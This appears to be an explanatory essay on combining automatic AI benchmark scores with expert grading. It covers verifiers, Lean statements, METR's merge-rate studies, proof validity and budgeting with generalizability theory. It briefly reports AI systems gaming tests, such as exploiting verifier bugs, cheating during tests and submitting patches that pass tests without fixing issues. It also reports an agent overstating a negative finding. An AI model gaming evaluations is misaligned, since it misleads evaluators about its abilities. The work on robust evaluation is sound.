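Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. This matters less than OpenAI's access to the original FrontierMath problems, because there are no answers to leak, and a correct solution is correct even if a developer needed 1,000 attempts to find it. But a company that can check its attempts privately may have an advantage over its competitors.

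Experts also check the solutions that the program accepts. According to *About FrontierMath* (Epoch AI, 2026), Epoch AI usually runs each model four times on each problem and notes on the problem's page when a verifier accepts a solution. It adds the solution to its headline count only after a mathematician confirms it. This precaution is sensible because a verifier may have a bug that a capable system could exploit. But experts need to review only the few solutions that pass, whereas First Proof's referees also had to read all the failed proofs.

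A verifier also can't show whether a solution matters. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* noted that when AI systems began to solve Erdős problems, it was hard to know how significant the problems were or how hard people had tried to solve them. Epoch AI therefore sorts its open problems into levels of significance, relying on mathematicians' opinions, chiefly those of its editorial board. Like First Proof's contributors, these mathematicians can make that judgement before anyone knows which systems will succeed.

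The separate set of 68 Erdős problems shows how quickly such a benchmark can lose usable problems. Astra solved two in its official run, with one attempt and up to 72 hours of working time per problem. By late October 2026, about two months after the set's release, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved. That count includes every solution, whether or not AI was involved, so it isn't a score for AI systems, but it means a quarter of the problems will soon be unsuitable for testing new models.

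Optimisation problems stay useful as benchmarks for longer because they have no fixed answer to find. Epoch AI gives the example of AlgoTune, which measures how much an AI system can speed up numerical programs. A program can score each attempt, and a system can keep improving after it beats the best human result. The evaluator still needs some hidden test cases to limit gaming.

### Formal proofs and what the statement means

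A verifier that adds up cubes can confirm a solution, but it can't show that no solution exists. For example, no three integer cubes add up to 4, but showing this takes a proof, because there are infinitely many integers to search. The proof is that a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and no three of those remainders add up to 4 or to 4 plus a multiple of 9.

Someone normally has to read a proof to check it, but Lean checks the proofs for the Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom chose these problems from a list of 652 open ones for their mathematical interest and difficulty.

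The computer checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the formal statement is what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose someone wants to state that subtracting a number and adding it back changes nothing, and writes (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers. In Lean this is false, because (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3. A system could correctly disprove the statement, but the disproof would not apply to the fact its author had in mind.

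Ambiguity can arise before anyone writes any Lean. In late 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124 as it appeared on Bloom's website. The proof was correct, but mathematicians then pointed out that this version was easier than the one in an earlier research paper, so the achievement was smaller than it first seemed.

Checking a statement is still much less work than refereeing proofs. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and an expert has to check it only once, however many systems attempt it. The expert needs to know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. They can test the statement by proving a few expected consequences from it, or by checking that it gives the right answer in simple cases. If a system settles a famous conjecture with a surprisingly short proof, someone should reread the statement before announcing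 the result.

Formal checking also covers only part of what First Proof's referees assessed. A proof that passes in Lean may be hard to follow, and it may reuse someone else's idea without credit. Mathematicians would still have to read it to find out whether it contains an idea they can use elsewhere.

### Using judgements that experts already make

Evaluators may not need to recruit their own panel to judge scientific or literary merit. Epoch AI suggests using existing institutions where people judge each other's work, and asks whether an AI system could publish a law review article, win a short-story contest or win a best paper award at a machine-learning conference. The judges there already have a standard that human authors have to meet.

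The organisers should agree to this beforehand, because a flood of AI submissions would take up a lot of their reviewers' time. They may also have to let reviewers judge the work without knowing that an AI system wrote it, or the result will partly measure attitudes to AI. One acceptance is weak evidence, given how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed, so an evaluator would need to submit many papers to learn much about the system from its acceptance rate.

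## Do the two kinds of test agree about the same systems?

If program scores and expert judgements always agreed, evaluators could stop paying experts. The most direct way to check for agreement is to apply both methods to the same pieces of work. Most studies that have done this concern computer code, which is easy to test automatically and many people are qualified to review.

### Code that passes its tests

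In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The programmers who originally did these tasks took 1.3 hours on average. METR ran the model's solutions against tests that those programmers had written and the model couldn't see. The solutions passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions and judged that the project could not merge any of them without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests.

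| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

The tests were informative about whether the code worked but nearly useless for judging anything else, although four solutions is a very small sample. Solutions that passed were still closer to finished. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair one, and its averages imply about 48 minutes for one that had failed.

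These reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and they reviewed no human work for comparison, so they may have been too strict. METR (2026) addressed both problems in a larger study. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI patches (proposed fixes) for 95 issues. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

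On average, the models passed the tests on a little over half of the issues, but the maintainers would have merged their patches on only about a fifth, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. The maintainers would also have merged only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment reduces the average gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even then, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

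The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke something else, or the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due only to code quality.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of producing mergeable work. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their code after reviewers comment on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for today's models is unknown.

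Faulty tests probably don't explain the gap. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but the overly strict tests that OpenAI found lower the automatic score and so narrow the gap.

### Three explanations for a gap

An automatic score can be higher than the experts' verdict because someone has gamed it. The two may also measure different abilities, such as making code work and making it easy to maintain. Or the judges may be so inconsistent that their verdicts are a poor measure of the work.

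Noise weakens the correlation between two measures even when they measure almost the same thing. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between a benchmark and expert judgement is 0.9. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and the expert scores have a reliability of 0.5, the evaluator will see a correlation of 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.60. An evaluator unaware of the noise might conclude that the benchmark misses much of what experts care about. In the table, the benchmark and the true correlation stay the same while the scores of more judges are averaged.

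| Reliability of one judge | Correlation seen with 1 judge | With 3 judges | With 10 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

An evaluator who knows both reliabilities can also use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliabilities' product to estimate the true correlation. This assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If judges see the benchmark score before they decide, their judgments may reproduce its errors, which would inflate the correlation.

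Noise is a much weaker explanation for a gap in level. Suppose 56% of a model's patches are good, and judges are equally likely to fail a good patch and to pass a bad one. However careless the judges are, they will pass at least half of the patches, because even flipping a coin would pass 50%. A drop from 56% to 21% therefore requires harsh judges or patches that are worse than the tests suggest.

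Three kinds of data help to separate the explanations:

| Cause of the gap | Two judges see the same work | Systems take new test items | Judges see human work in the same blind pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed score | They mostly agree | The automatic score falls | They prefer human work that has the same automatic score |
| Different abilities | They mostly agree | The automatic score holds up | They prefer human work that has the same automatic score |
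| Noisy judges | They often disagree | The automatic score holds up | They reject human work nearly as often |

Harsh judges may agree with each other perfectly, so duplicate judging won't reveal their harshness, but their scores for the human work will. A system can still cheat during a test made of new items, so someone also has to read the logs.

METR's second study included human work in the blind pool, but only one maintainer reviewed each patch and there were no new items. METR attributes about 11 of the 35 points to the maintainers' harshness, assuming that they were equally harsh on good patches from AI systems and from people. The adjustment also ignores any bad patches that they accepted, and correcting for those would make the remaining gap larger. The reasons for rejection suggest that this gap has two sources. Maintainers rejected some patches over style and standards, and the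 tests never measured the ability to meet those. Other patches passed the tests without fixing the issue, which shows that the tests were incomplete.

Contamination may not create a gap between the two kinds of test, because a model that has memorised the original human fix will pass the tests and the maintainers will probably like its patch too. In METR's first study, the agent sometimes found the human solution online, and METR excluded those runs. Including them would have made the two measures agree more closely, but both would have overstated the agent's ability.

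Designers can try to add abilities that tests leave out. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark built with more than 20 maintainers, who defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The benchmark combines tests with rubrics, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Cognition claims the benchmark's grading has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. Cognition sells a coding agent and this is its own figure, so an independent check with maintainers would be useful.

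### Right answers with invalid proofs

Mathematics allows a similar comparison, because a program can check the final answer while an expert checks the argument. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took contest problems with numerical or similar answers and collected solutions that reached the right answer. Judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or nearly been selected for it, then decided whether the proofs were valid.

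Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar scores on final answers, but when Dekoninck and colleagues also required a valid proof, Gemini lost only 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%.

Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs in the whole collection and agreed on 90.4% of those. Judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each makes mistakes independently at a rate p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5%. Wrongly rejecting 5% of valid proofs could explain most of Gemini's loss but only a small part of o3's. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the judges were probably too lenient more often than too harsh.

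*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing that the two kinds of test agree. It is a collection of research-level problems that has since grown to 77. Each asks for a proof, which the problem's author grades from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote it. Many also have follow-up questions that a program can mark. For the 45 problems with both kinds of grade, the correlation between the two grades was 0.51. GPT-5.4 came first on both measures, scoring 75% on the follow-up questions and completely solving 49% of the proof problems.

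Noise alone probably doesn't explain why the correlation was only 0.51. If the true correlation were 1, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be 0.26 to produce that result. Even if the automatic marks had a reliability of only 0.8, the reliability of the human grades would have to be as low as 0.33. That seems unlikely, because different graders gave the same overall score about 90% of the time in a small check. If both reliabilities were 0.8, the true correlation would be about 0.64.

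The two measures can disagree, as they do on a problem that asks for a closed formula (one that needs no long summation) for the number of graphs of a certain type. The follow-up questions ask for three particular values. One model found the closed formula and earned full marks. Another found a formula that requires a long sum, and the grader gave it 2 out of 3. A computer can work out the three values from either formula, so the follow-up questions can't distinguish between the two answers.

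Schmitt and colleagues regard final answers as a useful proxy for ability, which seems fair for comparing models. The correlation of 0.51 is for single answers, and much of the noise cancels out when an evaluator averages a model's results over dozens of problems.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work that has no final answer to check. They took one question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data has changed too much for a model to handle reliably. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for its running costs and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results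 as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and to writing that hid what the agent had found. In one case, the agent tried a few ways of detecting the change, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work.

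No program scored the engineering, so this isn't a strict comparison of two scores for the same output. But it is good evidence that the abilities are different, because a benchmark that rewards running experiments and fixing software would have given these agents a lot of credit. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered the question on engineering wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

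The reviewers were not blind, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will come soon. Prejudice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper raised many of the same objections. It was milder than the humans, mostly giving a "Weak Reject", but it never recommended acceptance in roughly fifteen reviews. However, it was given no good papers, so it may simply reject everything. Having independent reviewers judge the original human papers and the AI papers in one blind pool would have tested both the human reviewers and the AI reviewer.

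Two papers are also a tiny sample, since an agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would fail on both a quarter of the time. But the very low scores make bad luck less plausible, and a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had many of the same faults.

### Merge decisions outside experiments

Maintainers now receive thousands of AI-written pull requests in their ordinary work. Merge rates depend on much more than quality, so they can't simply be treated as expert verdicts.

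*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and humans' attempts to speed up code in the same projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. After approval, maintainers merged almost all of both. But 61% of the human pull requests without approval went in anyway, mostly because the authors merged their own work, compared with 12% for agents. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the agents' rate was 39% and the humans' was 35%. The agents look far behind on one definition and level on another. (*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found the opposite habit in its own sample, where submitters merged their own pull requests more often when an agent had written them.)

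Rejections are just as hard to interpret, because a maintainer will turn down a duplicate fix however good the code is. Of 600 rejected AI pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), only 17% had failed automated builds or tests. Others repeated work already done, added a feature nobody wanted, or never received a human response. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) also found that failed tests and issues already resolved elsewhere were the most common reasons AI-involved fixes went unmerged.

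Knowing that an AI system wrote the code may also affect how people judge it. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), projects merged 87.4% of agents' pull requests when nobody had disclosed the agent's involvement and 76.3% when someone had. They merged 78.9% of humans' pull requests. The gap between undisclosed and disclosed work was 6 to 11 points, depending on the adjustments. This may be prejudice, or people may disclose AI use more often in stricter projects. Either way, the gap is a good reason to hide the source from judges.

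### Agreement on ranking and agreement on level

Two tests can rank several systems in the same order but give them different scores. Suppose three systems pass 40%, 60% and 80% of a benchmark's items, and experts accept 10%, 30% and 50% of their work. The correlation is 1, but the benchmark overstates every system's success rate by 30 percentage points. A company choosing among the three could safely use the benchmark alone. But if it used the benchmark to decide whether the best system's work needed checking, it would expect 20% of that work to fail, when experts would reject 50%.

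METR's second study found a large difference in level and some difference in ranking. METR converted the results into time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
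| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The best model is the same in both columns, but GPT-5 ranks second on the tests and joint last with the maintainers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, is about 0.46 for all five models and 0.8 without GPT-5. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, so the difference in its rank may be real. But METR warns that these time horizons are unstable, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and small errors could easily reorder models that are only a few minutes apart.

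The tests overstated the time horizon by a factor of two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nearly 20 for GPT-5. If these figures are roughly right, an evaluator can't measure the gap for one model and apply the same correction to the next.

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. On the adjusted scores, the maintainers' merge rate rose more slowly than the test score by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be growing, shrinking or staying the same.

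## How should a fixed budget be divided between the two?

Exam boards have faced this question for decades. Many exams combine multiple-choice questions, which a machine can mark for almost nothing, with essays, which need a trained reader. American school students in the Advanced Placement (AP) programme take university-level exams that mix the two, so researchers can compare how much information each kind of question provides for the money.

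### The case for multiple choice, and the reply

Wainer and Thissen (1993) estimated in *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores* that a written test as reliable as a multiple-choice test would take 4 to 40 times as long to sit and would typically cost hundreds or thousands of times as much to mark. (A "constructed response" is any answer the candidate has to produce.) They also concluded that the multiple-choice section was a better measure of whatever the written section measured.

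Noise in essay scores can make a multiple-choice section predict a candidate's next essays better than a written section does. Suppose the skills measured by the two sections have a true correlation of 0.9, the multiple-choice section has a reliability of 0.9 and the written section has a reliability of 0.6. By the attenuation formula, the multiple-choice score correlates at 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or 0.66, with a second written section, while the first written section correlates with it at only 0.60. With these reliabilities, the written section predicts better if the true correlation is below about 0.82.

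The argument therefore depends on how similar the two skills are. *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993) found that the written sections of the AP computer science and chemistry exams measured mostly the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections. Both subjects have fairly definite answers, so history essays might give a different result. *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* (Wang, Drasgow and Liu, 2016), which covered ten AP exams, still described the evidence on mixed tests as equivocal.

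Livingston, in *Constructed-Response Test Questions*, accepts that multiple-choice questions may be an adequate substitute for written ones when scores on the two agree closely, but argues that close agreement can mislead. Typically, women who do as well as men on multiple-choice questions do better on written ones, even though the two scores agree strongly within each group. Scores that agree at one time also may not change together. In Livingston's analogy, the tallest children tend to be the strongest, but three months of physical training will make them all stronger without making any of them taller. He adds that when schools are judged by multiple-choice results, teachers have less time for the skills that only written questions test.

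The height example is the most relevant to AI. A benchmark may have ranked last year's systems as experts did, but if developers then work hard on one kind of skill, the old correlation is weak evidence about the new systems. The difference between groups may also have a parallel in AI, since METR found that GPT-5 ranked much lower in maintainers' judgments than on automatic tests, while Anthropic's models did not.

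### The Spearman–Brown formula

Wainer and Thissen's comparison depends on how a test's reliability grows with its length. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the formula for this in 1910. The same formula gives the reliability of several judges' average score.

Suppose candidates' true scores have variance T, and one question adds noise with variance E. The reliability of one question is r = T ÷ (T + E). Averaging k similar questions leaves T unchanged but divides the noise variance by k, so the reliability becomes T ÷ (T + E/k), which equals kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

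If one multiple-choice question has a reliability of 0.05, a test of 100 such questions has a reliability of 5 ÷ 5.95, or 0.84. If one essay has a reliability of 0.4, a candidate has to write eight to reach the same figure. At one minute per question and 45 minutes per essay, the multiple-choice test takes 100 minutes and the essays take six hours. A single essay is much more reliable than a single multiple-choice question, but the multiple-choice test is more reliable for the time it takes because it has so many more questions.

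The formula assumes that the extra questions resemble the existing ones and that their errors are independent. It also covers only reliability, not validity.

### More problems or more judges?

An evaluator who pays for expert grading can spend the money on more problems or on more judges for each problem. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, extends the Spearman–Brown idea to several sources of error at once. Evaluators can use it to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, and then to predict how reliable other designs would be.

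*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) applied it to practical tests in schools and the US military. Schoolchildren worked out which paper towel absorbs the most water or what was in a sealed electrical box. Marines performed tasks such as setting up a helicopter landing zone while two retired non-commissioned officers marked each step right or wrong.

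In all five datasets, raters added almost no error. The main problem was that people who did well on one task did badly on another.

| Test | Variation due to people doing better on some tasks than others | Reliability with one task and one rater | Tasks needed for a reliability of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science assessment | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
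| Navy machinists | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The Spearman–Brown formula gives nearly the same numbers of tasks, except for the riflemen, for whom it gives 29. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained rater may be enough and that the money should be spent on tasks.

They also found that ranking schools takes fewer tasks than measuring each school's level. With 100 students per school, the California assessment needed five tasks to rank schools with a reliability of 0.80, and 12 to estimate how good a school was regardless of the others. An unusually hard task lowers every school's score, so it distorts all the levels but has little effect on the ranking.

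The same calculation works for AI systems. If the same m judges grade a system's work on all n problems, then

reliability = S ÷ (S + P/n + J/m + R/nm)

where S is the variance in the systems' true abilities, P comes from systems being better at some problems than others, J comes from judges favouring particular systems, and R is everything else. More problems reduce P and R, and more judges reduce J and R. The table uses invented values (S = 30, P = 45, J = 5 and R = 20) and gives every design 12 gradings per system.

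| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 4 problems, the same 3 judges for all | 0.67 |
| 6 problems, the same 2 judges for all | 0.72 |
| 12 problems, the same judge for all | 0.74 |
| 12 problems, a different judge for each | 0.84 |

Using a different judge for each problem is best because all 12 gradings then help average out differences between problems and between judges. Each judge should still grade every system's work on their problem, so that a strict judge is equally strict with every system.

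But problems cost money too. If setting a problem and running a system on it costs c times as much as one grading, the best number of judges per problem is √(c × (J + R) ÷ P). With the values above, this is about 1.5 when c = 4 and reaches three only when c is about 16. First Proof has good reason to use two or three referees per solution, because suitable unpublished problems are scarce and it publishes a verdict on each proof as well as a total.

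### When judges matter more

Shavelson and colleagues' raters had trained on detailed scoring rules, but many AI evaluations have nothing comparable. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies generalizability theory to benchmarks scored by AI graders and finds that a single grader's preferences among systems limit reliability. The term J/m in the formula doesn't contain n, so adding items can't reduce it. With one grader, the maximum reliability was 0.60 for MT-Bench and 0.79 for Arena-Hard, two sets of open-ended questions for chatbots. On three of the four benchmarks studied, two graders with 30 items were more reliable than one grader with any number of items. On the fourth, AlpacaEval 2, one grader needed 153 items to match two graders with 30.

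Those ceilings come from a pool of nine AI graders. When the pool is limited to the six current-generation graders, three of the four benchmarks could reach a conventional standard of reliability with one grader. So the advice to get a second opinion is strongest for evaluators who must use a weak or untested grader. But AI gradings are so cheap that there is seldom a good reason to use only one.

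Another exception is work about which people disagree for good reasons, because one person's rating can't show how opinions differ. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied the trade-off between items and raters with data that included toxicity ratings. It found that collecting more responses per item can be an efficient way to detect a difference between systems, particularly when the measure accounts for the whole spread of opinions.

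Reliability depends on the choice of raters as well as their number. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), human raters of student writing reached a reliability of 0.81 with two tasks and two raters, while AI raters reached 0.71. The AI raters differed less in strictness but more in how they ranked the students. Adding tasks raised reliability for both groups.

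Some of the apparent difference between tasks may also come from variation between occasions. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a reanalysis of the school science data, concluded that a large part of the error came from students doing well on a task on one occasion and badly on another. In the part of the 1993 data where 26 students repeated two tasks after five months, this inconsistency accounted for 59% of the variation, compared with 32% for stable differences between tasks. An AI system may likewise solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Running it again on the same problem reduces that error without requiring a new problem, but an expert still has to grade the second answer.

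### A model of the whole budget

The larger decision is how much of the budget to spend on experts. The following model illustrates this decision with invented numbers and does not come from a published study.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know a system's ability, meaning the share of real tasks it does to experts' satisfaction. The automatic score equals that ability plus a gap plus noise. The noise shrinks as the evaluator adds items, but the gap stays, because it comes from causes such as gaming and items that test slightly different skills. The evaluator has subtracted the average gap for this kind of benchmark but doesn't know how far this system's gap differs from that average. The typical size of that difference (its standard deviation) is t. The expert score has noise but no gap.

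With n items and m expert gradings, the variances of the two scores are:

- automatic score: t² + a²/n
- expert score: e²/m

Here a is the noise of one item and e is the noise of one grading. If the evaluator weights each score in proportion to 1 ÷ its variance, the combined score has variance 1 ÷ (1/(t² + a²/n) + m/e²).

An item costs ca and an expert grading costs ce. The best split is the one where the last dollar spent on items reduces the error as much as the last dollar spent on experts. That gives:

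best number of items = (a × e × √(ce/ca) − a²) ÷ t²

The rest of the money goes to experts. If the formula gives more items than the budget can buy, the evaluator should spend the whole budget on items.

Let a and e both be 0.5, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result with an even chance of passing. An item costs $10, an expert grading costs $1,000, and the budget is $20,000. The $1,000 figure is realistic for difficult work, since 30 referees took two days to grade 39 solutions in First Proof's second batch, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. With these values, the formula becomes 2.25 ÷ t². The table rounds to whole gradings.

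| Typical gap (t) | Items | Expert gradings | Money for experts | Error with the best split | Error with items alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 900 | 11 | 55% | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 18 | 90% | 0.079 | 0.101 |
| 0.15 | 100 | 19 | 95% | 0.093 | 0.150 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 19 | 95% | 0.107 | 0.300 |

An error of 0.050 means the estimate is typically off by about 5 percentage points. Twenty expert gradings and no items would give an error of 0.112 in every row.

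The answer depends mostly on t, the typical size of the gap. If t is 5 points, the formula gives more than half of the money to experts, but they reduce the error by only about a tenth of a point, so an evaluator could reasonably leave them out. If t is 15 points, leaving them out raises the error from 9 points to 15. The old dispute about exams is also about the size of t. Wainer and Thissen in effect thought it was small, and Livingston gives reasons why it might not be.

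An evaluator who doesn't know t can still choose a compromise, such as 400 items and 16 gradings. If the evaluator then weights the two scores correctly, the error is 0.051 when t is 0.05 and 0.097 when t is 0.15, both close to the best possible.

The best number of items also doesn't depend on the budget, once the budget is large enough to pay for them. With t = 0.05 and only $5,000, the evaluator should buy 500 items and no gradings. With $200,000, the evaluator should buy only 900 items and spend the other $191,000 on experts, which brings the error down to 0.030, whereas items alone could never bring it below 0.050. Small and large organisations can therefore divide their budgets very differently and both be right.

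### Finding out how large the gap is

More items won't reveal t, because the gap affects all of them. The evaluator needs automatic and expert scores for the same systems.

Suppose ten systems are each tested with 400 items and 25 expert gradings. Noise alone would give the differences between the two scores a standard deviation of about √(0.25/400 + 0.25/25), or 0.10. If the observed standard deviation is 0.18, the gap accounts for the rest, and t is about √(0.18² − 0.10²), or 0.15. If t were only 0.05, the standard deviation would be about 0.11, which is hard to distinguish from noise. But the split has little effect on the error when t is small, so estimating t precisely matters less in that case.

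The 250 gradings in this example would cost $250,000, more than twelve times the budget they are meant to help divide, so it makes little sense for each evaluator to pay for them alone. Several evaluators could share one study of a widely used benchmark, or the benchmark's designers could do the study before release. Where a program and an expert can both mark the same piece of work, as they can with code, the study needs fewer gradings because chance variation in the problems affects both scores alike.

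METR's comparison of test results with maintainers' judgments suggests that t can be large, because the tests overstated some models' abilities far more than others'. An evaluator with a new benchmark also doesn't know the average gap, so they should choose a larger t.

### If the experts share a bias

The model assumes that expert errors average out, but a preference that most judges share, such as one for polished work, does not.

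Suppose the experts share a bias that is typically 0.10, and t is 0.15. With $20,000, the best split hardly changes (200 items and 18 gradings), but the error rises from 0.093 to 0.109. A budget of $200,000 would reduce the error to 0.035 without the bias but only to about 0.087 with it, and no budget can bring it below 0.083. Additional money is then better spent on a different kind of evidence, such as judges with another background, or on following some of the work until its results are known.

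The calculation also assumes that the experts' bias is unrelated to the benchmark's gap. If an AI grader scores the automatic part and gives higher scores to polished writing, as the experts do, both scores will be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will make the evaluator too confident.

### If gaming raises every score

Gaming can also raise all the scores by the same amount. The ranking then stays the same, and so does t, because t measures only how much the gaps vary. Neither the formula nor its error estimate will reveal the inflated scores.

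In the split for t = 0.05, with 900 items and 11 gradings, the automatic score gets 89% of the weight. If gaming has added 15 points to every system's automatic score since the evaluator last measured the average gap, the combined scores will be about 13 points too high, although their calculated error is only 5 points.

Eleven gradings of one system can't reveal a general rise of 15 points, since their error is also 15 points. But if the evaluator tests ten systems, the 110 gradings together have an error of about 5 points, so the rise should be visible. This is a good reason to keep paying for some expert grading even when, according to the formula, it adds almost nothing to any one system's result.

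### Stakes as well as shares

So far we have treated the gap as a fixed property of the benchmark, but in practice it also depends on what developers stand to gain from a high score. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why with an economic model of an employer and a worker with several tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that employment contracts very often specify fixed wages, even though economic theory implied that employers should pay for results. Their explanation is that a worker divides limited effort between tasks, some of which are easier to measure than others. If the employer pays a bonus for the easily measured task, the worker will move effort to it from the rest.

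The employer could also pay a bonus for the task that is hard to measure. But the worker's pay would then depend heavily on luck, and a cautious worker would want compensation for the risk. So it can be better to weaken the bonus for the task that is easy to measure, or even pay a fixed wage. The right reward for one task therefore depends on how well the employer can measure the others.

AI developers are in a similar position when customers, investors or regulators follow a benchmark. A developer with 100 weeks of engineering time can spend it on skills that raise the benchmark score or on qualities that only an expert would notice. A 5-point improvement will almost certainly show in the score on a 2,000-item benchmark, but it may easily go undetected with four expert-judged projects, because each project is worth 25 points. If the benchmark score also gets the publicity, the developer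 will probably spend most of the 100 weeks on the benchmark.

Changing how the budget is divided doesn't prevent this. In the example with t = 0.15, experts get 95% of the budget, but if the evaluator publishes a league table of the automatic scores, developers will still work on raising those scores. Evaluators can reduce the reward for tiny gains by publishing the automatic results in broad bands. They can also avoid basing any important decision on the automatic score alone. Raising the stakes on a small expert panel is riskier, because developers would then win or lose largely by chance and would have more reason to learn what pleases the judges.

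The analogy with employment is imperfect because evaluators don't usually pay developers, and a developer whose system is good only at benchmarks will eventually lose customers who notice. The risk of losing customers should limit the effect in areas such as programming, where users can quickly see whether the work is good. It limits the effect less in areas where users can't judge the work, which are also the areas where expert grading costs most.

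An evaluator who raises the stakes on a benchmark should therefore expect t to grow, and should measure it again. If t rises from 0.05 to 0.15 after a government starts to use the score, an evaluator who keeps the old split and weights will still calculate an error of 5 points, but the real error will be between 13 and 14.

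## How should the results of the two parts be combined?

Suppose a suite has 400 items that a program scores and four projects that experts grade pass or fail. System A gets 380 items right (95%) and fails every project. System B gets 280 right (70%) and passes all four projects. Depending on how the evaluator combines these results, the two systems can tie, or either can be disqualified.

### One weighted score

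If the items carry 80% of the weight and the projects 20%, A scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 0 = 76. B scores 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100, which is also 76. Someone who saw only the totals would think the systems were interchangeable, although A has completed no projects.

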